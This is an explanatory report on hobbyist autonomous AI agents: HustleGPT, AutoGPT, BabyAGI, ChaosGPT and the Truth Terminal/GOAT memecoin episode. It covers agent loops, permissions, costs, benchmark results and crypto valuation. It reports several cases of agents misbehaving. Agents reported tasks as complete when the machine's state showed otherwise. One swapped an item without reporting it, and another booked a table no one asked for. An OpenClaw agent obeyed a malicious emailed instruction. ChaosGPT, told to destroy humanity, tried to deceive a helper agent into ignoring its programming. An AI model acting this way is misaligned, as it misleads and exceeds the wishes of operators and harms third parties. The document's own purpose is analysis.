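# Hobbyist Autonomous AI Agents Given Wallets, Accounts and Open-Ended Goals

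## What a self-running agent is and how to measure its reach

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that a second program runs in a loop so that it can choose an action, see the result and choose the next action. Since March 2023, private individuals have been running agents at home and at their own expense, often with a goal as loose as "make as much money as possible" and unsupervised for hours at a time. Some gave the agent an email address or a social media account, and others gave it cryptocurrency or unrestricted access to the computer they use every day. An agent's operator is the person who sets it up, pays for it and can switch it off.

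Two free programs recur in this history. AutoGPT, from spring 2023, took a high-level goal from its user and had the model write and carry out a plan, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* described it at the time. OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025, began as a weekend project, according to *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026). It runs on the operator's own machine, and the operator messages it through WhatsApp or Discord, much as they would a colleague.

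AI researchers disagree about how much this matters. The Center for AI Safety argued in 2023 that once AIs can cause severe harm, only one person needs to ask them to do so. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, hold that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. If they are right, even a reckless user's agent is fairly weak.

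### The loop

A chatbot answers and then waits for the next message. A model inside an agent also produces only text, but the surrounding program treats text in a fixed format as a request for an action, such as opening a web page, running a command or sending an email. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and passes the whole conversation back to the model, which then writes its next request. Engineers call the actions a model can request its tools. Simon Willison, a programmer who once crowdsourced 211 definitions of "agent", eventually settled on a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*).

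Fortune (2026) lists restaurant reservations among the errands for OpenClaw, and a single reservation shows how the loop works. Suppose an operator asks for a table for two at an Italian restaurant on Friday at seven. The program sends the model this request, a list of the available tools and any standing instructions. The model writes a short plan and a request for a web search. The program runs the search and returns a page of results. The model then picks a restaurant and requests its booking form, which shows no tables before half past eight.

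The plan didn't cover that. The model can take the later table, try another restaurant or message the operator for instructions, and no human has made that choice for it. Suppose it takes the later table and fills in a name and an email address. The site then requires a card number to hold the booking. Depending on the settings, the program either supplies the card or pauses until the operator approves. When a confirmation email arrives, the model reads it and sends the operator a message that the table is booked for half past eight. That message contains no tool request, so the loop ends.

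*How the agent loop works*, a manual page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a programming task of about the same size. Claude repairs code that fails its tests in four turns. It runs the tests in the first, reads the files in the second, edits the code and reruns the tests in the third, and reports in the fourth. A larger task can chain dozens of tool requests.

The agent's memory is mostly the conversation itself. The result showing that seven o'clock was full, for example, is still in the text the model reads. When the conversation grows too long, the program shortens it, which is called compaction, and an early instruction can be lost. For anything that has to last longer, the agent writes notes to a file and reads them back later.

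A goal is open-ended when it gives an aim but neither the steps nor a stopping point. "Make as much money as possible" is open-ended, unlike the booking, which has a natural end. The loop still stops whenever the model writes a reply with no request in it, but the goal doesn't specify when that should happen. Anthropic sets no default limit on turns or spending in its kit for building agents, and recommends that developers set a budget because open-ended prompts can run long. OpenClaw stops a single run, but only after 48 hours by default, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*.

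Operators can also require approval for some tools and block others. The loop continues after a blocked request. Claude receives the refusal as a result, then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

### The timer

The agent described so far acts only when somebody writes to it. A timer makes it self-running. Every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login), OpenClaw sends the model a standing message telling it to read a checklist and follow it. The sample checklist in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* starts with quickly checking the inboxes for anything urgent. If nothing needs doing, the model gives a set reply, which the program discards. Otherwise, the model can call tools, and by default the program does not forward the outcome to the operator's messaging app. If the operator has asked it to, the agent can also rewrite the checklist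 and so set part of its own agenda.

Agents may make little use of this freedom. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers talked to them and tried to get them to make mistakes. The agents had email, chat accounts, an unrestricted command line and no limits on tool use. They could have written a list of steps towards a goal and worked through it each time the timer went off, but they almost never did. They mostly asked their owners for detailed instructions, including one agent whose owner had told it to act autonomously.

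Buggy timers may be part of the explanation. Scheduled jobs often failed to fire, so a person had to notice and restart them. But even after a software update, the researchers did not see the agents organise their own work unless someone spelled out how. The result covers two models of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and newer ones may need less human direction. It is still a good reason not to infer from an agent's settings how much it did alone.

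### What an account, a wallet and a computer each give

An account gives the agent an identity that other people can see and respond to. With an email address, it can write to strangers, receive their replies and register for other services. Getting the address is often the hard part. Shapira and colleagues wanted their agents to open their own mailboxes and found that this took a lot of human help, although occasionally an agent worked through the set-up by itself over several hours. Anyone who knows the address can also put text in front of the model, which cannot reliably tell a message from an order. Attacks that exploit this weakness are called prompt injection. Binns recounts how the researcher Matvey Kukuy emailed an OpenClaw agent a message containing a malicious instruction, which the agent acted on immediately.

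An agent can spend money through a payment card or a cryptocurrency wallet. The bank behind a card can decline a purchase, freeze the card or sometimes get the money back. A cryptocurrency wallet is a secret key, in effect a long password, and whoever holds it can send the coins at a given address. No bank approves the payment and nobody can reverse it. Software can use a wallet easily because it can store the key as text and doesn't need to prove its identity, but anyone who steals the key can also spend the coins. The operator's main protection is to keep the balance small, since an agent whose wallet holds $50 can lose only $50.

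Full access to a computer gives an agent the most reach, and it is the permission whose extent the operator is least likely to know. The agent usually gets this access through a browser and the command line, a text window that can run nearly any program on the machine. Websites remember a browser that has signed in, so a model that controls the browser can use those accounts without a password. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* therefore recommends a separate browser profile for the agent. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenClaw on a personal machine can by default access all local files, credentials and services. An operator who meant to share only a calendar may also have given the agent a bank login and an employer's chat. IMDA, the Singapore government's media and technology authority, similarly notes in its guidance that users may not realise which data the agent will read or disclose.

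The software does little by itself to narrow an agent's reach. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) describes OpenClaw's built-in security controls as limited, and adds that it can download and run code from outside sources while using whatever credentials it has. For agents shared within a company, OpenClaw advises using a dedicated machine and dedicated accounts, and not signing in to anyone's personal Apple or Google account. Shapira's group ran each of its agents on a rented virtual machine, separate from the researchers' own computers. A careful operator and a careless one can run the same program with the same model and differ only in how much harm a mistake could do.

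### Capability is not power

An agent's power is what it can actually change. It depends on the model's capability, which is what the model can do when it has the means, and also on money, permissions and other people's consent. For example, a model that writes excellent sales copy can't sell anything from a chat window alone. With an account it can publish the copy, and with a way to take payment it can collect money. But it still needs people who want the product, and the platform can close the account at will.

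Narayanan and Kapoor define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, quotes and disputes this passage in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group thinks that talking about power instead of intelligence obscures more than it explains. That may be true of the far more capable systems it has in mind, but the external limits on an agent with a small wallet and a new social media account are hard to ignore.

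*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates an agent's autonomy separately from its efficacy. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside direction, rated on six levels from none to full. Efficacy is the system's causal effect on its surroundings, which depends on how much control the agent has there and how consequential those surroundings are. For example, a financial adviser that can execute trades worth millions of dollars has greater efficacy than one that can only recommend them, even if both reason equally well.

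They distinguish between simulated environments, mediated ones (where the agent affects the world only through people who act on its output) and physical ones (where it handles objects directly, and the results may be irreversible). Most of what a hobbyist's agent does is mediated, since it writes things that people read and react to. A wallet fits these categories badly. A cryptocurrency payment moves no physical object, but it needs no human intermediary and can't be reversed, so in the most important respects it looks more like the physical case.

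All of these are ratings of what an agent could do. Reach is what it did, measured by the money it gained, the people it affected and the systems it altered beyond its operator's own property. An agent with full access to a computer has considerable power, but if it spends a week writing blog posts that nobody reads, it has almost no reach. Autonomy should also be measured by what happened, as the share of choices and actions in a particular case that no human made, approved or corrected. Each agent in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment had permissions that made it close to fully autonomous, but it was far from fully autonomous in practice.

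### Five questions to ask of every case

1. **What was the agent given?** This covers money, accounts, tools and the wording of the goal, along with anything the operator handed over without noticing.

2. **Which steps did a human take?** Opening an account, passing an identity check, restarting a stalled job and picking the best of several drafts all count. People started most of the actions in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, and a reader who saw only the agents' outgoing messages could not have known it.

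3. **What did it gain from others?** The operator's starting money is not a gain. A pile of coins multiplied by the latest price is only a paper value, which can be far more than a sale would bring. The agent's own word is weak evidence as well, because Shapira and colleagues recorded several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete and the state of the machine contradicted it. Public ledgers of cryptocurrency payments are better evidence of the sums, though they do not show whether a person or a program ordered the transfer.

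4. **Whom did it affect besides its operator?** An operator who loses savings to an experiment of their own has a private misfortune. Customers, strangers who receive its emails and people who buy a coin because an agent praised it did not sign up for the experiment.

5. **What stopped it?** The model may have written a final reply, or the run may have hit a time limit or a spending cap. Perhaps the money ran out, a platform closed the account, or the operator got bored. These endings say very different things about how far the agent would otherwise have gone.

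Many popular accounts answer only the third question. UN University's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026), an enthusiastic introduction to OpenClaw, describes a developer whose agent negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email while he slept. Evidently the agent had an email account and car dealers replied to it. But the story gives no name or source, and it leaves out who chose the car, who set the maximum price, whether anyone read the emails before they were sent, and what discount the developer would have got by asking himself.

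## HustleGPT, AutoGPT and ChaosGPT in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Within about three weeks, hobbyists had told the company's models to turn $100 into a fortune, run businesses unaided and destroy humanity. The models were far weaker than those of 2026, and the programs that ran them were only days or weeks old, so their failures are poor evidence of what an agent can do today. But the failures do show which parts of the work the models could not yet do, and who did those parts instead.

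### HustleGPT

On 15 March Jackson Greathouse Fall, a brand designer with fewer than 4,000 Twitter followers, told GPT-4 that it was now HustleGPT, an "entrepreneurial AI". *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it* (Mollman, 2023) reproduces the prompt. The model had $100, and its only goal was to turn that into as much money as possible, as quickly as possible, without breaking the law. Fall would be its link to the physical world. He promised to follow all its instructions and report the cash total, but ruled out manual labour.

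In HustleGPT, Fall left the choice of what to do to GPT-4, which wrote advice in a chat window, and he did the buying, typing and clicking himself. The setup was not an agent in the usual sense, because GPT-4 had no tools and did not run in a loop.

The model chose an affiliate marketing site for eco-friendly products called Green Gadget Guru, which would earn a commission when readers followed its links and bought something. Fall paid $8.16 for the domain name and about $28 for hosting. GPT-4 could not draw a logo, so it wrote a prompt for the image generator DALL-E 2, and Fall reworked the result in Illustrator, according to The Decoder. The model also generated an article about kitchen gadgets and instructions for Fall to spend $40 on Facebook and Instagram adverts. It later gave vaguer advice to hire a writer, try selling goods that a supplier ships directly to the customer, and develop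 subscription software. On the second day, Fall changed the goal and asked for $100,000 in cash.

Fall reported the company's finances in public updates. Windows Central's *ChatGPT tried to run a business... it failed* (2023) quotes his total for the first day as $163.84, which was his own $100 plus $100 from an investor, minus the cost of the domain and hosting. The balance exceeded his original $100 only because of the investment. A day later it was $1,378.84, including a new investment of $500, and Fall claimed that the company was worth $25,000. That was a paper value extrapolated from the price of a small share. At that valuation, $500 would buy 2% of the company.

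After four days, investments and donations had reached about $7,700. The Decoder traces the early money to investors and to advertising space that Fall sold on his Twitter account, which by then had around 100,000 followers. None of this money came from sales of eco-friendly gadgets. The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* points out that the investments probably would not have come without the excitement on Twitter.

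The business itself brought in $130 at most. Fall reported that figure by 22 March and said none of it came from sales, adverts or affiliate links, which leaves it unclear what anyone had paid for. Harrison Dupré, in *Remember That Guy Who Gave ChatGPT $100 to Start a Business?*, describes a site where every product category had the same picture of a green T-shirt and none led to a product. Most of the text was "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use to fill a page. Even if the $130 was genuine, the publicity raised almost sixty times as much.

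On 12 April Fall announced that he would put his other work ahead of HustleGPT. Many followers were angry, and some accused him of running a con. He stopped posting in May, and the website later disappeared. Harrison Dupré asked him about the project again but got no reply, and could not establish whether the $7,700 had ever gone into the business.

The operator's time limited the project. It had money left and GPT-4 could produce a new plan in seconds, but one busy person had to carry it out. Fall described the site to Harrison Dupré as an "AI directed website moving at human speed". The experiment never tested whether the plan was any good, because the site never had anything for customers to buy.

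### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

The next step was to replace Fall with software. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" under the HustleGPT label. He told Kahn (*BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, 2023) that he wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. A friend named his prototype BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence, though it was far from achieving that. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a company in Edinburgh called Significant Gravitas, published AutoGPT on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March. Richards also began with business in mind. The forum post *Auto-GPT open-sourced disaster* preserves an early description of AutoGPT as a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth".

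BabyAGI was the simpler program. In each cycle, it sent the model an objective and one task, stored the answer in a database, and then had the model add new tasks and reorder the list based on the result (Konwinski, 2023, *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects*). Nakajima's original version did not act on the answers. If the task was to email ten customers, it produced text about emailing them but sent nothing. Other developers soon built versions that could act.

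AutoGPT could act from the start. The user gave it a name, a short description and up to five goals, and the program put these into a long set of instructions, which Weng (2023) reprints. The instructions required the model to make its decisions "independently without seeking user assistance" and listed twenty commands. The model could use these commands to search Google, read a web page, write files, run code, send a tweet or start a helper agent on the cheaper model GPT-3.5. One command did nothing, and another marked the task complete and shut the program down.

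Every reply had to follow a fixed format, which made AutoGPT unusually easy to watch. Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, shows one step of a run whose goal was to build websites with VueJS, a programming toolkit:

- **Thoughts:** check for a new version of VueJS before starting on the site.
- **Reasoning:** the latest version will have the newest features and bug fixes.
- **Plan:** look for updates, install any that exist, then build the site.
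- **Criticism:** none.
- **Command:** search Google for the latest VueJS version.

The program asked the user before running the command. The user could approve it, approve a chosen number of steps in advance, type a correction or quit.

In continuous mode, which a user turned on by adding one word when starting the program, the agent ran every command without asking for approval until the model marked the task complete or someone stopped it. The manual, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, recommended against this mode and warned that the agent might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

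Whether AutoGPT acted "by itself" depends on which mode the user chose. In the normal mode a human approved every action, so strictly speaking the agent had no autonomy, though someone who presses the same key forty times is probably not reading each command carefully. Stories from that spring often leave out which mode was used.

Even when given a simple request, AutoGPT could do more than the user intended. In *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, published in The New Atlantis, computer science student Clayton O'Dell describes asking it to find a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two. The agent's task list also included making a reservation with his email address. He had not asked for a reservation, but he says the agent booked the table. He then read the warning about continuous mode, got scared and deleted everything he had downloaded.

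### The price of fifty steps

OpenAI charged for GPT-4 by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* (2023) lists the launch prices for the standard version as $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. That version could handle about 8,000 tokens of input and output combined. AutoGPT resent its instructions and recent history at every step, so the user paid for them again each time.

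Xiao calculates the price of a step that uses all 8,000 tokens, with 80% of them as input:

- Input: 6,400 tokens at $0.03 per 1,000 is $0.192.
- Output: 1,600 tokens at $0.06 per 1,000 is $0.096.
- One step therefore costs $0.288, and fifty steps cost $14.40.

According to Xiao, it was not unusual for AutoGPT to take fifty steps on a small task such as finding a Christmas recipe. AutoGPT also had no way to save a successful method for reuse, so a user who then wanted a Thanksgiving recipe would have to pay for the whole search again.

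The $14.40 is close to a worst case. New Atlas' *The insane promise* reports a trial of AutoGPT that spring in which one run made 94 requests and cost about 45 cents, or half a cent per request. Sending AutoGPT's standing instructions to GPT-4 just once would have cost around two cents, so most of the requests probably went to GPT-3.5, which AutoGPT used for jobs such as summarising.

Long runs were the main financial risk to operators. Xiao mentions users whose agents were still stuck in a loop after running all night. At one full-sized GPT-4 step per minute, eight hours would cost about $138. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental charges of this kind were the most immediate risk from such programs. Operators could guard against them by setting a spending limit on their OpenAI account.

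### Why AutoGPT got stuck

A New Atlas writer who had last programmed in the 1980s got AutoGPT working by pasting the error messages into ChatGPT. The writer's most successful test was a bot meant to find easy campfire songs. It chose five and began putting the lyrics and chords into text files. It swapped one song for another without reporting the change, but the result was good enough. It then started again and spent ten or more steps browsing music websites without adding to the list, until the writer stopped it. ChatGPT with a web search add-on produced a list almost immediately, although none of its links to song sheets worked.

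The other tests went worse. A bot for designing birthday cards worked for ten minutes and returned the text it had started with, plus three short bullet points about the design. Another, meant to look for technology stories, almost immediately got stuck in a loop of Google searches because it could not make sense of the websites. A third, meant to act as a social media manager, took twenty steps to write a bland strategy document and then also got stuck in a search loop.

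Several weaknesses probably combined to cause this. AutoGPT's instructions told the model that its short-term memory held about 4,000 words and that it should save anything important to a file. If the model didn't, it could forget what it had already tried and try it again. Weng adds that language models of the time struggled to change a plan after an unexpected error and sometimes made formatting mistakes, so much of AutoGPT's code existed to interpret their replies. Xiao puts more weight on the short list of commands. GPT-4 had to break every job down into those commands, which it often did badly, and some jobs could not be broken down that way.

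The song bot had a different problem. It had already done the job but kept going. AutoGPT gave it a command for finishing but left the model to decide when to use it. The same instructions told it to keep reviewing and criticising its own work. They also asked it to use as few steps as possible, but evidently that was not enough.

In November 2023, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) provided a more systematic test, with 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps to answer, such as finding the number of patients in a particular clinical trial. One of the researchers worked at AutoGPT, so the test was unlikely to be biased against it. The questions have three levels of difficulty, and the table gives the share each group or system answered correctly.

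| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with tools chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |

AutoGPT's 0.4% on the middle level is one correct answer out of 245 questions, fewer than GPT-4 got with no tools. It was also slow, taking almost eight minutes on an easy question, about as long as a person. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the way AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 was partly to blame. The second row supports this, because the same model scored twice as high on the easy questions when a person picked its tools. The comparison is rough, since the researchers chose tools by best guess and the available tools kept changing. But even with this help, GPT-4 failed every question on the hardest level, so a better program alone would not have overcome the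 model's limits.

AutoGPT answered about 5% of the questions correctly across all three levels. By October 2025, the best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) had reached about 65% on the 165 questions whose answers are public. The two scores cover different sets of questions, but that can't explain such a large gap.

Some users reported gains in 2023. Joshua Browder gave AutoGPT access to his bank account and email, and announced at the end of April that he was $217.85 better off. Most of this seems to have come from cancelled subscriptions and a complaint about in-flight Wi-Fi. Browder runs DoNotPay, a company that sells this sort of service, and New Atlas suspects that the company's app handled most of the tasks. A few days earlier, David Steen had posted a demonstration of an AutoGPT-based agent that signed a cryptocurrency payment and swapped one coin for another. Software could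 therefore operate a wallet by April 2023, though a single swap doesn't show that it could trade at a profit.

AutoGPT's popularity had little to do with results like these. In its first seven days, the project collected 44,000 stars on GitHub, which work like public bookmarks. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, later counted about 178,000 stars. By then, AutoGPT had become a platform for building and running agents.

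### ChaosGPT

On 5 April 2023, six days after AutoGPT appeared, a YouTube video showed a copy of it with a new name and an unusual set of instructions. The operator had cast the agent as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, and had turned on continuous mode despite the warning. The Quint's *There's an AI Bot Named ChaosGPT* lists its five goals:

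1. Destroy humanity.
2. Establish global dominance.
3. Cause chaos and destruction.
4. Control humanity through manipulation.
5. Attain immortality.

Each goal came with an explanation. IFLScience's *An AI Program Is Currently Trying to Destroy Humanity* quotes the explanation for the third goal, that the AI takes pleasure in chaos for its own amusement. The set-up assigned the model a villain's role, so the model had not come up with the goals or explanations by itself. Its later output stayed in character.

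The agent could browse the web, read and write files, run code, start helper agents and post on Twitter. The video lasts about 25 minutes, and its first step is a plan in the usual AutoGPT form that, apart from its subject, could be for a blog like Green Gadget Guru. Futurism reproduces the plan: search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article on the topic, and work out how to use the weapons in the long term.

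The search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. ChaosGPT then planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in destructive weapons, but made no attempt to find a bomb or the materials for one. It also planned to manipulate people only by legal means, probably because AutoGPT instructed every agent to choose simple strategies "with no legal complications".

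ChaosGPT then started a helper agent on GPT-3.5 and asked it to research deadly weapons. The helper replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT wrote a plan to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming, but the helper still refused, so ChaosGPT went back to searching Google. ChaosGPT's main model, also from OpenAI, had accepted much worse goals without objection. It is unclear which model this was, since The Decoder names GPT-3.5 while Futurism links the project to GPT-4.

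Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), which appeared the day after the video, reported that ChaosGPT had only two tweets and 19 followers at that point. One tweet called human beings destructive and selfish and promised to eliminate them. The video ended before the agent had finished or given up, so the first coverage does not show what would have stopped it.

The attention allowed the project to continue. Harrison Dupré's *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic* reports that it was still going, with a new plan of attack, and quotes the bot's output saying humans were naive to think they could stop it.

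ChaosGPT was limited partly by its tools, but not by any caution on its operator's part. A search engine and a new Twitter account gave it little means of obtaining a nuclear weapon. It could also run code on an internet-connected computer, which a more capable model might have put to serious use, but it mostly searched and tweeted. A commenter under *Auto-GPT open-sourced disaster* pointed out that agents of this type needed a paid call to OpenAI's servers for every step, so the company could shut them down by refusing their requests.

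## Truth Terminal and the GOAT coin in 2024

ChaosGPT attracted plenty of attention on Twitter in April 2023, but no money. In October 2024, Truth Terminal, also called Terminal of Truths, attracted both on the same site, by then renamed X. Strangers created a cryptocurrency based on a joke by Truth Terminal, a bot that could write posts, and sent the bot almost two million of the coins. Traders then drove up the price until the gift was worth $1 million on paper. Headlines soon described the bot as the first AI millionaire, although it could not spend any of the money.

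### From two chatbots to an account on X

Andy Ayrey, whom The Information describes as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, started a side project called Infinite Backrooms on 19 March 2024, in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talked to each other about the nature of existence. According to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, the conversations turned strange and often obscene, and kept returning to "goatse", a notorious shock image from the 1990s. In April Ayrey published a mock-scholarly paper, co-authored with Claude, about a religion based on the image.

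Ayrey then trained another model on this kind of material. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, identifies the model as a version of Llama 70B, which anyone can download and retrain. Ayrey told Agnew in an interview, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that the new training text came to perhaps 500 megabytes. On 17 June he gave the model an X account, where it posted crude jokes and musings to a few dozen followers.

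Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm a16z, came across the account that summer and began joking with it. In *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, Squiffs quotes the negotiation that followed, in which the bot requested $10,000 to $15,000 for "ai tunings" and another $20,000 to $30,000 in case it got "locked up". On 9 July Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin. The bot also proposed a coin that people could buy only if they had engaged with the bot enough, and users began messaging it in the hope of qualifying.

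On 10 October, Truth Terminal posted "I think I'm going to call them Goatseus Maximus", according to Know Your Meme's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)*. An anonymous person promptly launched a coin with that name, GOAT for short. Unchained reports that Ayrey told the bot it had apparently "goaded the degens" (reckless traders) into making a coin. Traders who had already bought GOAT pressed the bot to talk about it, and the bot soon wrote that it endorsed the coin. When an X user asked where to send it some GOAT, the bot replied with a wallet address and received about 1.93 million coins.

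### How a memecoin gets its price

A memecoin has no business behind it, so its price depends entirely on how many people want it. GOAT's creator launched it on pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a memecoin in minutes without programming. Buyers pay in SOL, the currency of the Solana payment network.

A formula called a bonding curve sets the price, not the creator. The price rises with every purchase, and rises faster as more coins sell, as *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) explains. Late buyers therefore get fewer coins for the same money and need others to buy after them to make a profit. GOAT started with a total value of about $4,000, according to Squiffs. With a billion coins, each cost about $0.000004, and 1.93 million would have cost about $8.

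A coin that sells well enough leaves the curve and moves to an open exchange, which traders call graduating. Kamat (2026), in *What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin "Success"*, recalls finding that only 0.198% of coins, or about 1,650, graduated within 24 hours. Kamat published that figure almost two years after GOAT's launch, so the odds in 2024 may have been different.

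On the exchange, people trade with a pool that holds GOAT and SOL. Anyone can put in one and take out the other, and the ratio of the two in the pool sets the price. Every sale of GOAT leaves more GOAT and less SOL in the pool, which lowers the price of GOAT.

### What 1.93 million GOAT would have fetched

In mid-October 2024, Unchained valued all GOAT at $268 million, while two of the busiest pools together held about $5.6 million. The calculation below assumes a hypothetical single sale of Truth Terminal's whole gift into those pools. For simplicity, it also assumes that they form one pool, split evenly between SOL and GOAT, with no fees.

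- **Price:** $268 million divided by one billion coins is $0.268 a coin.
- **Paper value:** 1.93 million coins at $0.268 comes to about $517,000.
- **The pool before the sale:** $2.8 million in SOL and about 10.4 million GOAT.
- **The pool after the sale:** the GOAT stock rises to about 12.4 million. The usual formula keeps the product of the two stocks constant, so the SOL stock falls to about $2.36 million.
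- **Proceeds:** the seller takes out the difference, about $437,000, and the price drops to $0.19.

The sale would have brought in 84% of the paper value, so that value was not absurd, but the total for the whole coin was. A sale of $437,000 would have reduced that total by about $77 million, and all the holders together could have got at most $2.8 million by selling into those two pools.

The calculation also leaves out how other traders would react. Solana's ledger is public, so they would have seen the bot's wallet selling, and they were easily frightened. Lazar recounts that GOAT once plummeted because someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts. By 25 October, he thought the market had grown enough for the bot to sell and keep a good part of the value.

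GOAT's value changed so quickly that any figure for it needs a date, and sometimes an hour. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reports that its total value passed $225 million on Tuesday 15 October, while Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), a report of the same date by a company that tracks cryptocurrency wallets, puts it above $300 million. The table follows the original gift through later prices, including the peak from CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus* and prices from MarketBeat's *Goatseus Maximus Crypto Price Prediction, Value and Chart* and Delta's *Goatseus Maximus*.

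| Date | Price of one GOAT | All GOAT | 1.93 million GOAT | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024 (launch) | $0.000004 | $4,000 | $8 | Squiffs |
| 15 October 2024 | $0.33 | $330 million | $635,000 | Arkham |
| 20 October 2024 | $0.52 | $520 million | $1.0 million | Lazar |
| 25 October 2024 | $0.70 | $700 million | $1.4 million | Lazar |
| 17 November 2024 (peak) | $1.36 | $1.36 billion | $2.6 million | CoinMarketCap |
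| 4 September 2025 | $0.079 | $79 million | $152,000 | MarketBeat |
| 12 August 2026 | $0.014 | $14 million | $27,000 | Delta |

By August 2026, the gift of GOAT that had made the bot a millionaire was worth about half the amount Andreessen had sent it in bitcoin. Buyers had lost interest without anyone having to shut anything down. Trading fell from about $120 million a day in mid-October 2024 to about $1.3 million in 2026, according to CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*. Anyone who bought at the peak and held on has lost 99% of their money. CoinMarketCap counts roughly 76,000 wallets that still hold some GOAT, although one person can own several.

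The wallet as a whole is harder to value than the gift, because people kept sending it other coins. On 15 October, Arkham valued its contents at about $656,000, nearly all of it in GOAT. Nine days later the figure was $3.9 million, according to Coin Edition's *“Truth Terminal” Turns $50k into $3.9M Trading Solana Memecoins*. The headline is wrong to credit trading, since the coins were gifts and the bot could not trade.

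By late October the wallet held more than 300 kinds of coin, most with no real value. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard, because people who looked up the famous wallet would see the name of any coin sent there. The largest holding was SCOOP. Fans had found a sketch for the coin in the old Claude conversations, in which a character called Tim wanted half the supply for himself. They launched it and sent the wallet that share, which was worth $7 million on paper one morning and $4.4 million later that day.

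The blog amistrongeryet explains the problem with a hypothetical example in which its author issues 150,000,001 Stevecoins and sells one to a friend for a dollar. The other 150 million are then worth $150 million on paper, but nobody will pay that for them. SCOOP was in a similar position because one wallet held half the supply, and there was little chance of finding buyers for that much at the quoted price.

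### The bot's part and the humans' part

Truth Terminal wrote the posts, including the one that gave the coin its name and the one that endorsed it. Accounts differ on how freely it posted. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, present it as an autonomous chatbot. Lazar relays Ayrey's account that it could post freely, except that Ayrey filtered out racism and selected which posts it replied to. Blockworks reported that Ayrey approved the posts.

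Ayrey gave Agnew the most detailed description: "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions". A language model can continue the same text in many ways, and each continuation is a branch. Ayrey read several, picked a promising one and had the model carry on from there. He told Agnew he was unsure where the "agent" was in this process. His account deserves more weight than the others because he ran the system, and claiming more independence for the bot would have made a better story.

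He also handled all payments, because the bot could not sign transactions. Many people used prompt injection to try to make it send them coins, but Lazar points out that this was futile for the same reason. Some later agents, including Lobstar Wilde, could send money themselves and had no such protection.

A stranger created GOAT, others donated the coins to Truth Terminal, and traders supplied all the money that supported GOAT's price. Andreessen said he had no connection to GOAT and owned none.

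On 21 October, Ayrey disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, according to IQ.wiki, and said it would go against his integrity to trade on what he knew about the bot. Four days later his coins were worth over $800,000 on paper. His and the bot's holdings were all gifts and together came to about 0.3% of the supply, far too little to control the market. But he was choosing posts for a bot that promoted a coin he owned, and Protos notes that this brought legal duties about advertising and disclosure.

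A human in the loop can also leak what an agent is about to post. Squiffs reported in *Mysterious Wallet Frontruns Truth Terminal’s Memecoin Shill* that an unidentified wallet had bought a coin called RUSSEL minutes before the bot posted about it. The buyer may have known about the post in advance or simply guessed well.

### Did the bot cause the rise?

There is a decent case that the bot's posts contributed to GOAT's rise. Almost all of the millions of memecoins on Solana fail to catch on, but the bot had been posting for months before GOAT existed. According to The Information, the bot started promoting the coin without any prompting from Ayrey, and the coin's total value passed $500 million within ten days. A coin launched shortly before in honour of Fi, another AI account on X, had not caught on, so a link to an AI was not enough by itself. *Existential Conversations with Large Language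 Models* (2024) treats GOAT as a vivid example of "hyperstition", a fiction that becomes real because people act on it.

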